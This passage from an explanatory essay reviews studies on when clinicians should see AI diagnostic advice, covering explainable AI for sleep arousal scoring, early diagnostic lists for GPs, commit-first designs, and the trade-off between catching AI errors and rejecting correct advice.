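*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared AI help given from the start with AI used as a later check. Eight sleep specialists marked arousals in overnight recordings of brain activity and other body signals, not in medical images. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

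The specialists worked with no AI, with an AI that gave no explanation, or with one that showed its confidence and the signals behind each detection. Some of the help was available from the start, and some only when the specialists reviewed their own marks.

AI with explanations worked best as a later check, improving the detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over AI without explanations. Checking later also made the total counts more accurate. But later checks and explanations both took more time, and most of the specialists preferred help from the start.

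These results come from only eight people. In the main comparison with unaided experts, Kraft and colleagues also scored everyone against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so agreeing with the AI would tend to raise a specialist's score. The task may also suit a later check unusually well, because a specialist who marks hundreds of short events over a night can easily miss a few, and the AI can point to them. With a single diagnosis from one radiograph, the doctor has to reconsider the whole answer.

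### When early suggestions help

The main argument against making clinicians answer before the AI is that their first ideas influence what they do next. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* cites evidence that family doctors may miss a cancer if they don't consider it early. Advice may come too late if the doctor has already settled on another diagnosis.

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested when to show doctors possible diagnoses. In the study, 297 general practitioners each diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking for information. The cases were written and included no images. One group worked without help, a second saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and a third gave a diagnosis first and then saw the alternatives they had not yet ruled out.

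The doctors were right 63% of the time without help, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the early list was significantly better than no help. The results for the early and late groups overlap, so the evidence that early lists help is stronger than the evidence that late lists don't.

The early list had 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, so unlike an early verdict, it gave the doctors no favourite to anchor on. By contrast, radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list of five often followed its first item when it was wrong. The early list also always included the correct diagnosis, which a real program couldn't guarantee.

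The equivalent for the ward doctor would be a reminder, before opening the radiograph, to consider pneumonia, a collapsed lung and several other conditions. The AI would show its own answer later. This would combine the early list with a commit-first design. It fits both sets of results, but neither experiment tested it.

Making doctors ask for the AI's help carries a greater risk, because they may rarely ask. Kostopoulou and colleagues describe a trial of Isabel, a diagnostic program that doctors consult when they want advice. Junior doctors in children's clinics sought and read its suggestions only about 2% of the time. An on-demand design could therefore prevent over-reliance mainly because few doctors would use the AI at all.

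### The price of delay

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make clinicians reject correct advice. Le and colleagues describe two studies in which radiologists who answered first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. This is a serious drawback because rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice in the head CT trial.

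Suppose a delay raises the share of wrong advice that clinicians overrule by $X$ percentage points and lowers the share of correct advice they follow by $Y$. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, the delay increases the number of appropriate decisions only when

$$(1-p)\,X > p\,Y$$

If the AI is right 95% of the time, $X$ must be more than 19 times $Y$. If clinicians overruled 70% of its mistakes instead of 50%, they would avoid one error per 100 cases. Following correct advice 1.1 percentage points less often would cancel that benefit. The delay could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were much more harmful than the ones it caused.

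These methods also take time. A 30-second wait per image adds 50 minutes to a list of 100 screening images. Answering before seeing the AI's answer may add little time for radiologists who already write down their findings, but considering two opposed explanations for every normal image would be hard to justify.

The extra effort may build people's own skills, which immediate accuracy doesn't measure. In an experiment with 628 people, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary one-sided explanations with ones that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. The contrasting explanations made people better at deciding on their own, without making their assisted decisions less accurate. A hospital that trains residents might accept some delay for that benefit.

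One way to limit the delay is to slow clinicians down only when they disagree with the AI. Xu and colleagues suggest giving a brief rationale for routine cases, and showing similar cases or conflicting features when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. This would save time on most images, but it wouldn't help when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. If the ward doctor and the AI both mistook a collapsed lung for pneumonia, the software would treat the case as routine and wouldn't prompt anyone to check the diaphragm again.
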